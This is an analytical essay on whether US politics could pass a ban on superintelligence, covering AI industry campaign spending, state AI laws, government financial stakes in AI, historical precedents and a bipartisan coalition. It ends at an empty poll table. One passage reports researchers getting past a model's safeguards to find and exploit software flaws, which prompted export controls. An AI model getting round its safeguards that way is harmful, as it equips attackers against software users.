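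Democratic campaigns thought criticizing the technology industry would help them. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races for Congress or governor with advertisements that did so, which by some estimates cost up to $60 million. Democrats and their allies had run only two such advertisements from 2020 to 2024. One in North Carolina attacked Laurie Buckhout, a Republican, for having the support of an AI super PAC. If voters turned against candidates like Buckhout for taking the industry's help, the spending did change votes, but against the candidates the donors supported. Tech Oversight campaigns against the large technology companies and wants Democrats to keep using this message, so its count is better evidence of what campaigns believed than of what changed votes.

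OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Researchers could test this by comparing neighboring television markets in the same district, if the networks bought more advertising in some than in others. If the spending worked, the candidates the networks backed should have done better, relative to earlier elections, in the markets where more of the advertising ran.

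The closest thing to a test of a pro-ban candidate was the Michigan race between Abdul El-Sayed and Mike Rogers. Three weeks before the election, El-Sayed called for a ban on superintelligence and on AI systems that repeatedly improve themselves. Alliance for a Better Future spent just over $1 million supporting Rogers, but El-Sayed won. His win shows that a candidate can call for a ban and win a competitive state, at least when Democrats are winning nearly everywhere. The industry did not make a serious effort to stop him, so the effect of such an effort is still unknown.

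### Research on money and policy

Campaign money could also influence politicians after they take office, but studies have found weaker evidence of this than many critics of the industry expect. In *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder reviewed nearly 40 studies of campaign contributions and votes in Congress. About three-quarters of the results showed no significant effect, or an effect in the opposite direction. Legislators mostly vote with their party and their own beliefs, and donors tend to give to people who already agree with them.

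Studies of roll-call votes don't capture influence at earlier stages, though. A donor might persuade a committee chair never to hold a vote, or get a clause removed from a bill. Either would first require access to the right person.

In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), Kalla and Broockman tested whether donating to campaigns helps people meet senior officials in Congress. A liberal campaign group asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members who lived in the district and had donated to campaigns. The researchers randomly assigned whether each request described the visitors as local campaign donors or only as local constituents. The member of Congress or the chief of staff took part in 12.5% of the meetings with visitors described as donors, and in 2.4% of the others.

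The experiment randomly assigned which offices knew about the donations, so differences between the offices cannot easily explain the gap. That makes it better evidence of cause and effect than any comparison of donations with votes. However, it measured access, not whether anyone changed a position. It also tested ordinary donors, who had given far less than Brockman or Andreessen Horowitz. If large donors get a similar advantage, spending on safe seats makes more sense than the election results suggest, because the winners will be in Congress when AI bills come up.

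The largest study of lobbying, *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), found that the side with more money was only slightly more likely to win. Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues took a random sample of 98 issues on which people were lobbying the federal government and followed them for about four years. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials, identified the sides on each issue, and compared the sides' resources with the outcomes.

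Part of the explanation is that wealthy groups often oppose one another. When banks fight retailers, there are rich companies on both the winning and losing sides. AI companies are similarly divided over state laws and safety rules, but most of them would probably unite against a ban on superintelligence. Their money might then have more influence than money did on the average issue in the study.

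Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page reached a gloomier conclusion in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They found that the views of average citizens made almost no difference to whether the government adopted a policy, once they had allowed for the views of the affluent and of interest groups. They studied 1,779 proposed policy changes that pollsters had asked the public about between 1981 and 2002. For each, they estimated support among people with middle incomes and people near the top of the income scale, recorded which major interest groups took sides, and checked whether the government adopted the change within four years. A change had an 18% chance of adoption when about a fifth of affluent people supported it, and a 45% chance when four-fifths did.

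Critics have attacked both the statistics and the interpretation:

- **Agreement between classes.** Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien (2017), in *When Do the Rich Win?*, found that middle-income and rich people were on the same side of about 90% of the proposals. On the 185 where they differed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle 47%.
- **Weak predictions.** Omar Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, pointed out that the model accounts for only about 7% of the variation in outcomes. He also showed with simulations that it can find no influence for average citizens even when they have some.

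Gilens and Page anticipated the point about agreement, arguing that citizens who get what they want only because rich people also want it have no power of their own. Their argument matters less for a ban that both groups support. Affluent people own most of the shares that would lose value under a ban, but they may also want to protect their children, so it would take polling to find out whether they oppose a ban more than other people do.

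### Why blocking a law is easier than passing one

On about 60% of the issues that Baumgartner and his colleagues followed, policy had not changed after four years. Opponents of a change have an advantage because they need to block it at only one stage. If a bill has to get through five stages and has a 70% chance at each, its overall chance is 17%. Lobbyists who halve its chance at any one stage cut that to 8%. Supporters who make one stage certain raise it only to 24%.

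Defenders of existing policy also benefit from delay. Congress can deal with only a few subjects a year, so opponents of a bill often need only to stall it. They can warn of unintended consequences without agreeing on an alternative. And existing policy already reflects earlier victories by powerful groups, so those groups have less reason to ask for anything new.

AI companies have the advantage of defending existing law when they oppose a ban, because developing superintelligence is now legal. They lose that advantage when they need Congress to pass a new law, such as one preempting state AI laws. By December 2026 Congress had not passed preemption, despite support from Trump and from a network with more than $100 million. Crypto companies did get a new law, the GENIUS Act, but they were asking for rules that would make their product more respectable, while the AI companies wanted Congress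 to remove protections that many voters liked.

### From SB 1047 to the executive order

State legislatures have passed several laws on frontier AI, and most of them became weaker along the way.

| Measure | Outcome | What it lost |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 | A new agency, some penalties and lawsuits before any harm; then the whole bill |
| California's SB 53 | Signed in September 2025 | Compulsory outside audits |
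| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025 with agreed amendments | A prohibition on releasing unreasonably dangerous models; nine-tenths of the maximum fines |

Scott Wiener, then a California state senator, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down. The state could have sued developers if they failed to take reasonable care and a model caused a catastrophe. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, as did several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi.

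In August Wiener accepted amendments, some of which Anthropic had requested. The amendments removed a proposed state agency and the criminal penalties for lying to it. They also stopped the attorney general from suing over careless safety practices before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

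Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of how people used them, and might give the public a false sense of security. In his veto message, he also noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He may have vetoed the bill because of lobbying, fear of losing the industry, honest disagreement with it, or all three. AI super PACs are very unlikely to have influenced him, since Leading the Future did not launch until August 2025.

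A year to the day after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, another of Wiener's bills. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, protects employees who raise concerns, and sets fines of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic endorsed it. Unlike SB 1047, the stricter bill that companies had stopped, it does not make developers liable for disasters or require them to be able to shut a model down. Legislators also dropped a plan for outside audits before the final vote.

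New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations. Technology companies and their trade groups lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul for changes, and she signed it in December only after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. The amended act keeps the requirement for safety plans and makes companies report incidents within 72 hours, but it no longer prohibits the release of dangerous models, and the maximum fine is $3 million.

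The prohibition was the part of the law most like a ban, and it was dropped even though it would have applied to only a few dangerous models. Leading the Future announced in November 2025, while Hochul was deciding what to do, that Bores would be its first target. The timing fits the theory that a threat to one politician deters others, but lobbyists were also pressing Hochul directly, and she could copy California's weaker law.

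Trump tried to override such laws on 11 December 2025, about a week before Hochul signed. In an executive order, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and threatened to withhold some broadband grants from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. He acted alone because Congress had refused to override the laws, including in a 99–1 Senate vote that July. The Campaign Legal Center argues that the AI industry's donations to Trump, which began with his inauguration, had already brought the industry clear policy benefits. Trump also had his own reasons for wanting light regulation.

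An executive order cannot repeal a state law. The order could make states hesitate, but Hochul signed the RAISE Act in spite of it.

State legislators have since become more ambitious. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, reported in November that California had announced proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI laboratories. In Congress, Lori Trahan's new version of the FRONTIER Act would set a federal minimum for AI rules. Wiener, who wrote both of California's bills, won a seat in the House with Public First's help. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so a new governor will decide whether to sign any bills that result from California's proposals.

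## Whether governments that fund AI can still restrict it

A legislature that banned superintelligence would cost its own government money. Governments own shares in AI suppliers, tax the fortunes AI creates and use AI models in their own work. They have previously restricted technologies they had a stake in, but the best-known restrictions were either brief or applied to taxpayer-funded projects.

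### Five kinds of stake

Intel announced in August 2025 that the US government would buy 9.9% of the chipmaker. The government paid with $8.9 billion of grants it had already awarded. Phillips (2026), in *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning*, calculates that the shares were worth about $61 billion in June 2026 and $24 billion in early November. The $37 billion fall equals about half a percent of yearly federal spending and did not force Congress to cut anything. The holding therefore gives officials only a mild reason to protect chipmakers.

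Owning a stake in an AI developer would give a government a stronger conflict of interest, because a ban would hurt developers most. *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes talks about such a stake. Donald Trump has argued that Americans will like AI better if they share in its success (Hale, 2026, *'It would make 'em rich'*). If he is right, public ownership would also make a ban less popular.

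Tax revenue matters most in California, which must pass a balanced budget and relies heavily on taxing investment gains and stock pay. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *The 2027-28 Budget* (2026) explains that the stock market boom made the state's income tax collections grow at twice their usual rate for three years. The office expects a $2 billion deficit in 2027–28 if the market only slows. *Becerra faces $2 billion budget deficit as potential AI bust looms* (Yu, 2026) reports that the deficit could reach $15 billion the following year, or $35 billion if shares crash in 2027. Closing even the $15 billion gap without new taxes would mean reversing nearly every expansion of state services since 2019.

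Sisney (2026), in *Taxes $7.7 billion ahead of forecast since April*, calculates that if recent tax collections continued, California would be about $30 billion ahead of its June projections by mid-2028, compared with the $11 billion the analysts expect. Under either forecast, California's 52 House members and two senators would have to vote on a federal ban knowing what a crash would do to schools and health care in their state.

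This dependence has not stopped California from regulating AI. Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 during the boom, and in September 2026 he ordered officials to speed up a state law on independent oversight of AI companies, as Cappelletti reported. But neither measure threatened share prices much, so they don't show what a governor would do if a law put billions in revenue at risk.

The federal government also briefly earned money from chip sales to China. Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang arranged for the company to route its H200 chips through the United States, where the government could collect a 25% tariff (Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026)). Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) put licensed sales at $2.4 billion in the third quarter, which would have yielded $600 million if the tariff applied to all of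 them. In November the government issued new export restrictions, and Nvidia announced the next day that it had stopped shipping the chips. Officials were evidently willing to risk this income, but it was too small for the budget to depend on.

Governments are also customers of AI companies. The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, directs the Energy Department to build AI models for science using the national laboratories' data and supercomputers. Agencies that depend on advanced models have a reason to ask for an exemption from any ban, and an exemption for the armed forces would leave a legal way to build superintelligence. Alex Sobel's draft bill would prevent this in Britain by binding the Crown, which means the ban would also apply to the government and its armed forces.

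Some governments have made AI part of their industrial strategy. In its AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025, Britain promised faster planning decisions for data centers and a twentyfold increase in public computing capacity by 2030. The following month, the European Commission announced InvestAI, hoping to raise €200 billion, partly for very large data centers it calls gigafactories. Stan (2026) reports in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* that the gigafactory plans had reached €30 billion by August 2026, most of it unfunded. Europe would therefore lose little public money if it abandoned the plans now.

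The Gulf states have more to lose from a ban on superintelligence than Europe does. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state investment company, has bought shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Under a narrow ban, Britain could still use its data centers for today's AI, but MGX's shares would lose part of their value. That could make the United Arab Emirates reluctant to join a treaty.

National prestige can matter even when no money is at stake. In May 2026 Trump delayed an executive order on voluntary reporting of advanced AI releases, saying he did not want to threaten America's lead over China (Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026)). Voluntary reporting would have cost the economy almost nothing, so fear of losing investment does not explain the delay well.

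A government's desire for prestige can also be a reason to restrict AI. In a piece published by RUSI, Des Browne argues for a ban by appealing to the British government's ambition for "AI sovereignty" and to its hosting of the first AI safety summit in 2023.

### When one body promotes and polices a technology

A government with a stake in AI has to decide who will enforce restrictions on it. Officials responsible for both growing an industry and keeping it safe may neglect safety, because the results of growth, such as a new power station, are easier to see than an accident that was prevented.

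The US Atomic Energy Commission had conflicting duties for twenty years. In 1954 Congress told it to encourage private nuclear power and also to license reactors. In the mid-1960s the commission updated an earlier study of the damage a severe reactor accident could do, but it did not publish the new estimates, which were worse. At hearings in 1972, some of its own experts doubted that emergency cooling systems would work as the industry assumed.

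Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and safety, and a separate agency, later absorbed into the Department of Energy, took over research and development.

Separation reduced the conflict but did not settle how strict the regulator should be. In 2024 Congress required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to rewrite its mission statement so that it would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy. In 2025 Trump ordered the commission to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months and dismissed one of its commissioners. Supporters of nuclear power had complained for years that the agency was too slow, so some of these changes may have been overdue. Still, these actions show that politicians who want an industry to grow can pressure a regulator even when it has no duty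 to promote that industry.

The Department of Artificial Intelligence that Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar propose would mostly avoid the old commission's conflict, because promoting AI is not among its main duties. Its weakness is that a single secretary would run it and answer to a president who might be promoting AI through every other department. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has five members with fixed terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. That structure gives a regulator more protection, though it did not stop Trump from dismissing a commissioner.

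The FRONTIER Act would create a sharper conflict, because it gives the commerce secretary emergency powers over AI models. The Commerce Department also promotes American exports and arranged the government's stake in Intel. According to Semafor's *Lip-Bu Tan sought US blessing for Intel's stock sale* (2026), Tan, Intel's chief executive, telephoned Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick before a planned sale of $15 billion of new shares in August 2026. Under the act, the secretary would also decide whether to halt a model that runs on the industry's chips.

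### Sanders's public fund

In June 2026, three months before he proposed a ban, Sanders introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act. The bill would give the public a stake in the largest AI companies through a one-time 50% tax on their stock, payable in shares. A government-owned investment fund would hold the shares.

The tax would apply to any company with at least $200 million in annual AI revenue, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026). Companies with other businesses would have to split off the AI part, and the government would take half of it. The president would nominate seven commissioners from a bipartisan list from Congress, and they would vote the government's shares.

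The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* estimates that a 5% annual dividend would pay everyone in America more than $1,000:

- $7 trillion × 0.05 = $350 billion a year
- $350 billion ÷ 340 million people = about $1,030 each

If a ban on superintelligence later halved the fund's value, a family of four would lose about $2,060 a year.

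Since 1982, Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker cut the payment roughly in half, to $1,022, to help close a budget gap. Two years later he dropped his campaign for reelection while trailing badly, and the winner had promised larger payments. Walker had other political troubles, but few Alaskan politicians now treat the dividend as a minor issue.

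Sanders's fund could tie households to the AI industry more closely than Alaska's ties them to oil, because Alaska's fund invests around the world. Axios points out that Sanders's fund could not sell its shares and that the bill does not explain how the fund would pay the 5%. The obvious source is dividends from the companies, but several of them now spend more than their operations bring in. People waiting for their payments would then want AI profits to rise quickly.

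Sanders answers that ownership also brings control. He wants the public to have "the ability to slow it down", and the commissioners could use their votes to block harmful decisions. With half the votes, they could stop shareholders from electing directors who intended to build superintelligence. They would not need a new law to do this, so 41 senators could not block it with a filibuster.

But this control would have gaps. A president who wanted to win the race with China could choose the most enthusiastic candidates on Congress's list. A laboratory with little revenue would also escape the tax, though a ban would still cover it. Safe Superintelligence, for example, began in 2024 with a plan to build superintelligence before selling anything else.

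The Intel case also suggests that a government's power over companies comes mainly from being a government. The US government's shares in Intel carry no board seat, and it has agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most matters. Yet it had great influence over Intel before it owned any shares. *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) describes court documents that include notes of a call in which a Commerce Department lawyer warned Intel not to mistake the proposed deal for a negotiation. Intel's lawyers say the board did negotiate and won better terms. A judge will hear the shareholder lawsuit over the deal on 10 December.

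Japanese law requires the finance ministry to own more than a third of Japan Tobacco, a large cigarette company. When parliament restricted indoor smoking in 2018, it exempted more than half of the country's restaurants. The ministry's shares were not the only reason for the exemption, since restaurant owners also lobbied for it. But after decades of part-ownership by the government, Japan was still not a leader in tobacco control.

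Sanders could reduce the conflict by letting the fund gradually sell its AI shares and buy a broad mix of investments, as Norway does with its oil money. Households would then depend less on AI, but the commissioners would lose votes with every sale. Or Congress could pass the ban before creating the fund. Share prices would then already reflect the ban, so it would not lower anyone's dividend.

### The order against Anthropic

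The Trump administration provides the strongest recent evidence that a government can restrict an industry it promotes. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, points out that the executive order Trump signed on 2 June 2026 disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models. Ten days later the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national access to its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

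Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws and write code that exploited them (Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*). The government responded in stages:

1. On 12 June Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which imposes an export license requirement immediately. It covered foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's own employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).
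2. Anthropic shut off both models for all customers to make sure it complied (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026)).
3. On 26 June the department let selected partners use Mythos 5 again. They included major American companies and government agencies, as Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* reported.
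4. On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls. Anthropic had promised to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for releases, and report malicious activity. Both models returned on 1 July.

According to Lawfare, a legal publication, this was the first time a government enforced export controls to limit access to an AI model. Officials acted on disputed evidence. Anthropic found that weaker models could reproduce the results, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives called the threat overstated. This is evidence that governments will sometimes restrict AI even when the danger is less obvious than the pandemic was in 2020.

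But the order lasted 19 days and did not stop any of Anthropic's development work. Anthropic was also still a private company. Its shares began trading in November, so a similar order now could cause losses for savers within minutes. The order also applied to only one developer, whose customers could switch to a rival, whereas a ban would stop all developers at once. Agencies that wanted Mythos back were among the first to get it, which suggests that official use makes a long restriction harder to maintain.

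### Congress and the supersonic transport

In 1971 Congress ended the supersonic transport (SST), a prestigious technology program that President Nixon wanted and in which the government had already invested heavily. The planned airliner was meant to fly at more than twice the speed of sound. John F. Kennedy had launched the program in 1963, after Britain and France agreed to build Concorde. The government was paying about 90% of the cost of developing Boeing's prototypes and expected to recover its money through royalties on each aircraft sold.

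The SST program involved at least three of the stakes governments now have in AI. The government stood to earn royalties, wanted to support the aircraft industry, and did not want to fall behind. Concorde and a Soviet rival were flying by 1969. Richard Nixon, labor unions, and Washington State's two influential senators lobbied hard for the SST. Opponents objected to sonic booms, airport noise, possible damage to the atmosphere, and the cost.

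The US Senate voted 52–41 in December 1970 against further funding for the supersonic airliner program, but House and Senate negotiators extended the funding for a few months. On 18 March 1971 the House voted 215–204 to end it, and the Senate agreed six days later by 51–46. A new rule had made House members' votes on such amendments public, so they could no longer support the program without their constituents knowing.

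Boeing immediately laid off thousands of workers in the Seattle area, where unemployment was already above 10%. In May the House reversed itself and voted 201–197 to revive the SST. But Boeing's chairman said restarting would cost at least another $500 million, and the Senate rejected the revival by 58–37.

Congress accepted those job losses even though the industry, the unions and the president all warned of them. But the SST was a small part of the economy. Nixon requested $290 million for it in the 1971 budget, less than 0.03% of GDP, while AI data center construction accounts for about 0.6%. The layoffs were also concentrated around one city, so most members of Congress could vote against the program without hurting their own constituents. AI construction and ownership of AI shares are spread much more widely.

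The voting rules favored the SST's opponents as well. A program that needs new money every year ends if either house refuses to fund it. A superintelligence ban has to pass both houses, and ending Senate debate on it would take 60 votes, nine more than the 51 that ended the SST. Congress also left companies free to build supersonic airliners with their own money, but none did at the time because the aircraft made little commercial sense without public funding. AI companies already have private funding and would continue unless the law stopped them.

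### Nixon and biological weapons

Two years earlier, on 25 November 1969, Nixon had announced that the United States would no longer possess or use biological weapons and would limit its research to defenses such as vaccines. The army destroyed its stocks over the next few years. Part of its main biological weapons laboratory, at Fort Detrick in Maryland, became a cancer research center, and some of the laboratory's scientists moved to the new work.

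Nixon renounced biological weapons without waiting for a treaty or for proof that the Soviet Union would do the same. His advisers considered the weapons unreliable in battle and unnecessary for a country with nuclear weapons. They also worried that poorer countries would learn from American research how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The decision therefore served American interests and won Nixon praise abroad.

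A government that thought superintelligence uncontrollable could reason as Nixon's government did about biological weapons, since a weapon that might turn on its owner is worse than an unreliable one. But Trump and many of his advisers expect superintelligence to be decisive, which nobody in Nixon's government believed about anthrax. There were also no companies selling biological weapons and no pension funds invested in them.

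The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its own program. This did little harm to the United States because it still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A country that gave up superintelligence while a rival secretly built it might have no comparable protection, so verification is much more important for an AI treaty than it was for the biological weapons treaty.

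### How a superintelligence ban differs

| Decision | What the government stopped | Who lost most | Whose agreement it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons, 1969 | Its own weapons program | Army laboratories | The president |
| Supersonic transport, 1971 | Its own spending | Boeing, other contractors and their workers | Either house of Congress |
| Order against Anthropic, 2026 | Foreigners' access to two models | One company and its customers | The Commerce Department |
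| Superintelligence ban | All development, by anyone | Developers, suppliers and shareholders | Both houses, including 60 senators, and the president |

In all three precedents, officials used powers they already had, and the people who lost money had few places to block the decision. A superintelligence ban would need a new law and would forbid companies from spending their own money on developing it. A government's stake would also matter more, because officials who wanted to protect that stake could try to stop the bill at any stage.

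Governments that fund AI could still rule out superintelligence in their own programs. A US president could bar federal laboratories and the armed forces from pursuing it, as Nixon did with biological weapons, and Congress could refuse to fund it, as it did with the supersonic transport (SST). OpenAI and Anthropic could continue with private money, but they would lose the government as a potential customer, and fewer agencies would have a project to protect when Congress voted on a ban.

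## Whether a left–right coalition can outweigh the industry

Bernie Sanders, a democratic socialist, and Steve Bannon, a podcaster and former White House adviser to Donald Trump, both want much tougher limits on AI. Supporters of a superintelligence ban hope that people on the left and right who distrust the industry can together defeat it in Congress. A similar coalition beat AI companies in the Senate in July 2025, when senators voted 99 to 1 to remove a clause the companies wanted, but its members did not have to agree on any rules of their own.

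### The Statement on Superintelligence

The nonprofit Future of Life Institute published its one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. It calls for a "prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is both "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that the work will proceed "safely and controllably".

More than 50,000 people signed within weeks, and the total kept rising. An early count of 71,390 included 5,000 signatures from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. These numbers are modest for a worldwide petition, so the range of signers matters more. Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck signed, as did Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* also lists Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs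 of Staff, Paolo Benanti, who advises the pope on AI, and five Nobel laureates. (The institute gives money to Transformer's publisher.) The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the signers the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

The institute wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many prominent people oppose a rush to superintelligence, so that people who hold this view also know that others hold it. A senator who privately favors a ban may keep quiet for fear of being the only one, and a public list of respectable names reduces that fear.

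The Statement was easy to sign because it was short. Bannon and Rice did not have to agree on who would enforce the prohibition, how to punish violators, what to do about China or even what counts as a scientific consensus. Legislators drafting a bill would have to settle all of these questions.

### The Pro-Human Assembly

The same institute brought the two wings together at a conference called the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington on 15 September 2026. Curi (2026), in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*, reported that Sanders called regulating AI "as American as apple pie" and accused both parties of being "asleep at the wheel". Bannon followed him on stage and said Americans would not be "supplicants to the oligarchs anymore".

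The speakers largely agreed that the country needed stronger safeguards but disagreed about which ones. Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI. Bannon wanted to "quarantine" the whole AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party before turning to rules for American companies.

According to *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, backed a pause on advanced AI the next day. Warren has fought large companies for most of her career, so her support helped Sanders among Democrats but did not show that the event had widened the coalition.

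Some AI company employees joined it the following week by endorsing Sanders and Greg Casar's bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thought superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly and warned against "playing such games". Cappelletti reported that Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, considered an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path.

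These endorsements are valuable because the employees understand the technology and could lose money or their jobs if the bill passed. But thousands of people work at the two companies, and a few endorsements do not show what most of them think. Employees may have more influence inside their companies than in Congress. For example, Greg Brockman withdrew his $25 million political donation after OpenAI's staff objected.

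### What each wing fears

Sanders mainly fears that a few billionaires will control the economy and democracy, and that AI will escape everyone's control. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who joined him in proposing a moratorium on data centers, gave more immediate reasons for it. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, published by Sanders' office, she objected to immigration agents using AI for surveillance, to sexually explicit fakes of women and children, and to rising electricity bills.

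Conservatives share the worries about jobs and children but have others too. Many religious Christians regard AI as a kind of "false god", according to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026). Other conservatives still resent social media companies for perceived censorship during the pandemic and expect AI companies to treat them no better.

These fears lead to overlapping demands. In May 2026 more than 60 of Trump's allies, including Bannon and the conservative activist Amy Kremer, asked him to test and approve the most powerful models before companies released them (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). Sanders and Casar's bill would also require approval before release after its pause ends. The two wings therefore agree more on licensing than on a ban.

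The letter did not persuade Trump at first. That week he declined to sign an order on AI after technology billionaires urged him not to, according to Fortune. Although Bannon's allies could mobilize voters, the billionaires had direct access to the president.

### How the Senate voted 99–1

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, proposed in 2024 that Congress temporarily stop states from regulating AI. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, took up the idea at a hearing in May 2025, where Sam Altman told him it was hard to imagine complying with 50 different sets of rules. House Republicans then put a ten-year moratorium into Trump's 940-page tax and spending bill. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, voted for the bill and later admitted she had not known it contained the moratorium.

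Cruz rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal money to keep it in a budget bill, which needs only a simple majority. The Senate's parliamentarian accepted this (Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*). A state that enforced its AI laws would lose access to a $500 million fund. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, argued that the wording also endangered the $42 billion federal broadband program.

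David Sacks, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen supported the moratorium. Its supporters argued that a patchwork of state rules would help China catch up.

The moratorium's opponents were much more varied. They included 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general and legislators from all 50 states. The conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress both opposed it, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. So did the House Freedom Caucus and more than 140 civil society groups (Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*). Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who blames a chatbot for her 14-year-old son's suicide, wrote to senators that the moratorium would let companies sell dangerous products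 "with impunity".

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, worried about child safety and her state's ELVIS Act, which forbids using AI to copy musicians' voices without permission. On 29 June she and Cruz announced a compromise that cut the moratorium to five years and exempted laws on child safety and on people's voices and likenesses. But a state could still lose the money if an exempted law placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. The Consumer Federation of America's *New AI Moratorium Deal Makes Provision More Dangerous for Consumers* (2025) called the new version worse than the old one.

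The deal lasted less than a day. Nguyen, in *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, describes how it collapsed on 30 June:

1. In the morning the conservative lawyer Mike Davis persuaded Bannon to open his show, *War Room*, with an attack on the compromise. Davis says 3,000 people then contacted their senators 9,000 times.
2. Bannon telephoned Blackburn and promised her his audience's support.
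3. At about 8 p.m. Blackburn withdrew from the deal, saying it could let technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". An hour later she and Cantwell filed an amendment to delete the moratorium.
4. Blackburn, Josh Hawley and Rand Paul gave the Democrats 50 votes, one too few. Susan Collins of Maine then signed on.
5. Supporters of the moratorium waited for Trump to endorse the compromise. Davis had urged the White House to keep him out of it, and Trump made no statement.

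Soon after 4 a.m. on 1 July, the remaining Republicans gave up their opposition to the amendment. Even Cruz voted for it, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted against it.

Blackburn's office denies that Bannon changed her mind. The Future of Life Institute's head of government affairs supported Bannon and Davis's account, but all three had reason to advertise the coalition's strength. Cruz blamed "outside interests" and said the compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had kept to it.

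The Senate opposed the industry much less than the margin suggests. The result that evening depended on four Republicans, and most of the others switched sides only when they were going to lose. A ban would again need a few Republicans, but the vote would be much harder.

| | Deleting the moratorium in 2025 | Passing a ban in 2027 or 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Votes needed in the Senate | 51 | 60 to end debate |
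| Republicans needed | 4 | 4, if Democrats hold 56 seats and stay united |
| What supporters must agree on | Removing one clause | A definition, penalties and an enforcer |
| Trump's position | Silent in public | Opposed |
| Result if supporters lose | States lose money for enforcing AI laws | Developing superintelligence stays legal |

The moratorium's opponents had to win a vote, because the clause was already in the bill and delay alone would not have removed it. But they could oppose it for different reasons. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the Republican governor of Arkansas, defended the right of states to regulate AI, which is no reason to support a new federal department. Blackburn said states should keep their laws until Congress passed national rules on children's safety and privacy. Neither position implies support for a ban.

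### What the polls asked

Polls show wide agreement that AI is moving too fast, but few include a question about a ban. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) presents one by the Associated Press and NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a poll for a new group founded by Alex Bores, whom AI super PACs helped defeat in New York. Giella cites Gallup and Politico polls without giving their sample sizes. The Future of Life Institute published its own poll with the Statement, and Enterprise AI World's *Several Top Names Call for Action* gives some of the results.

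| Who ran or commissioned the poll | Sample | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
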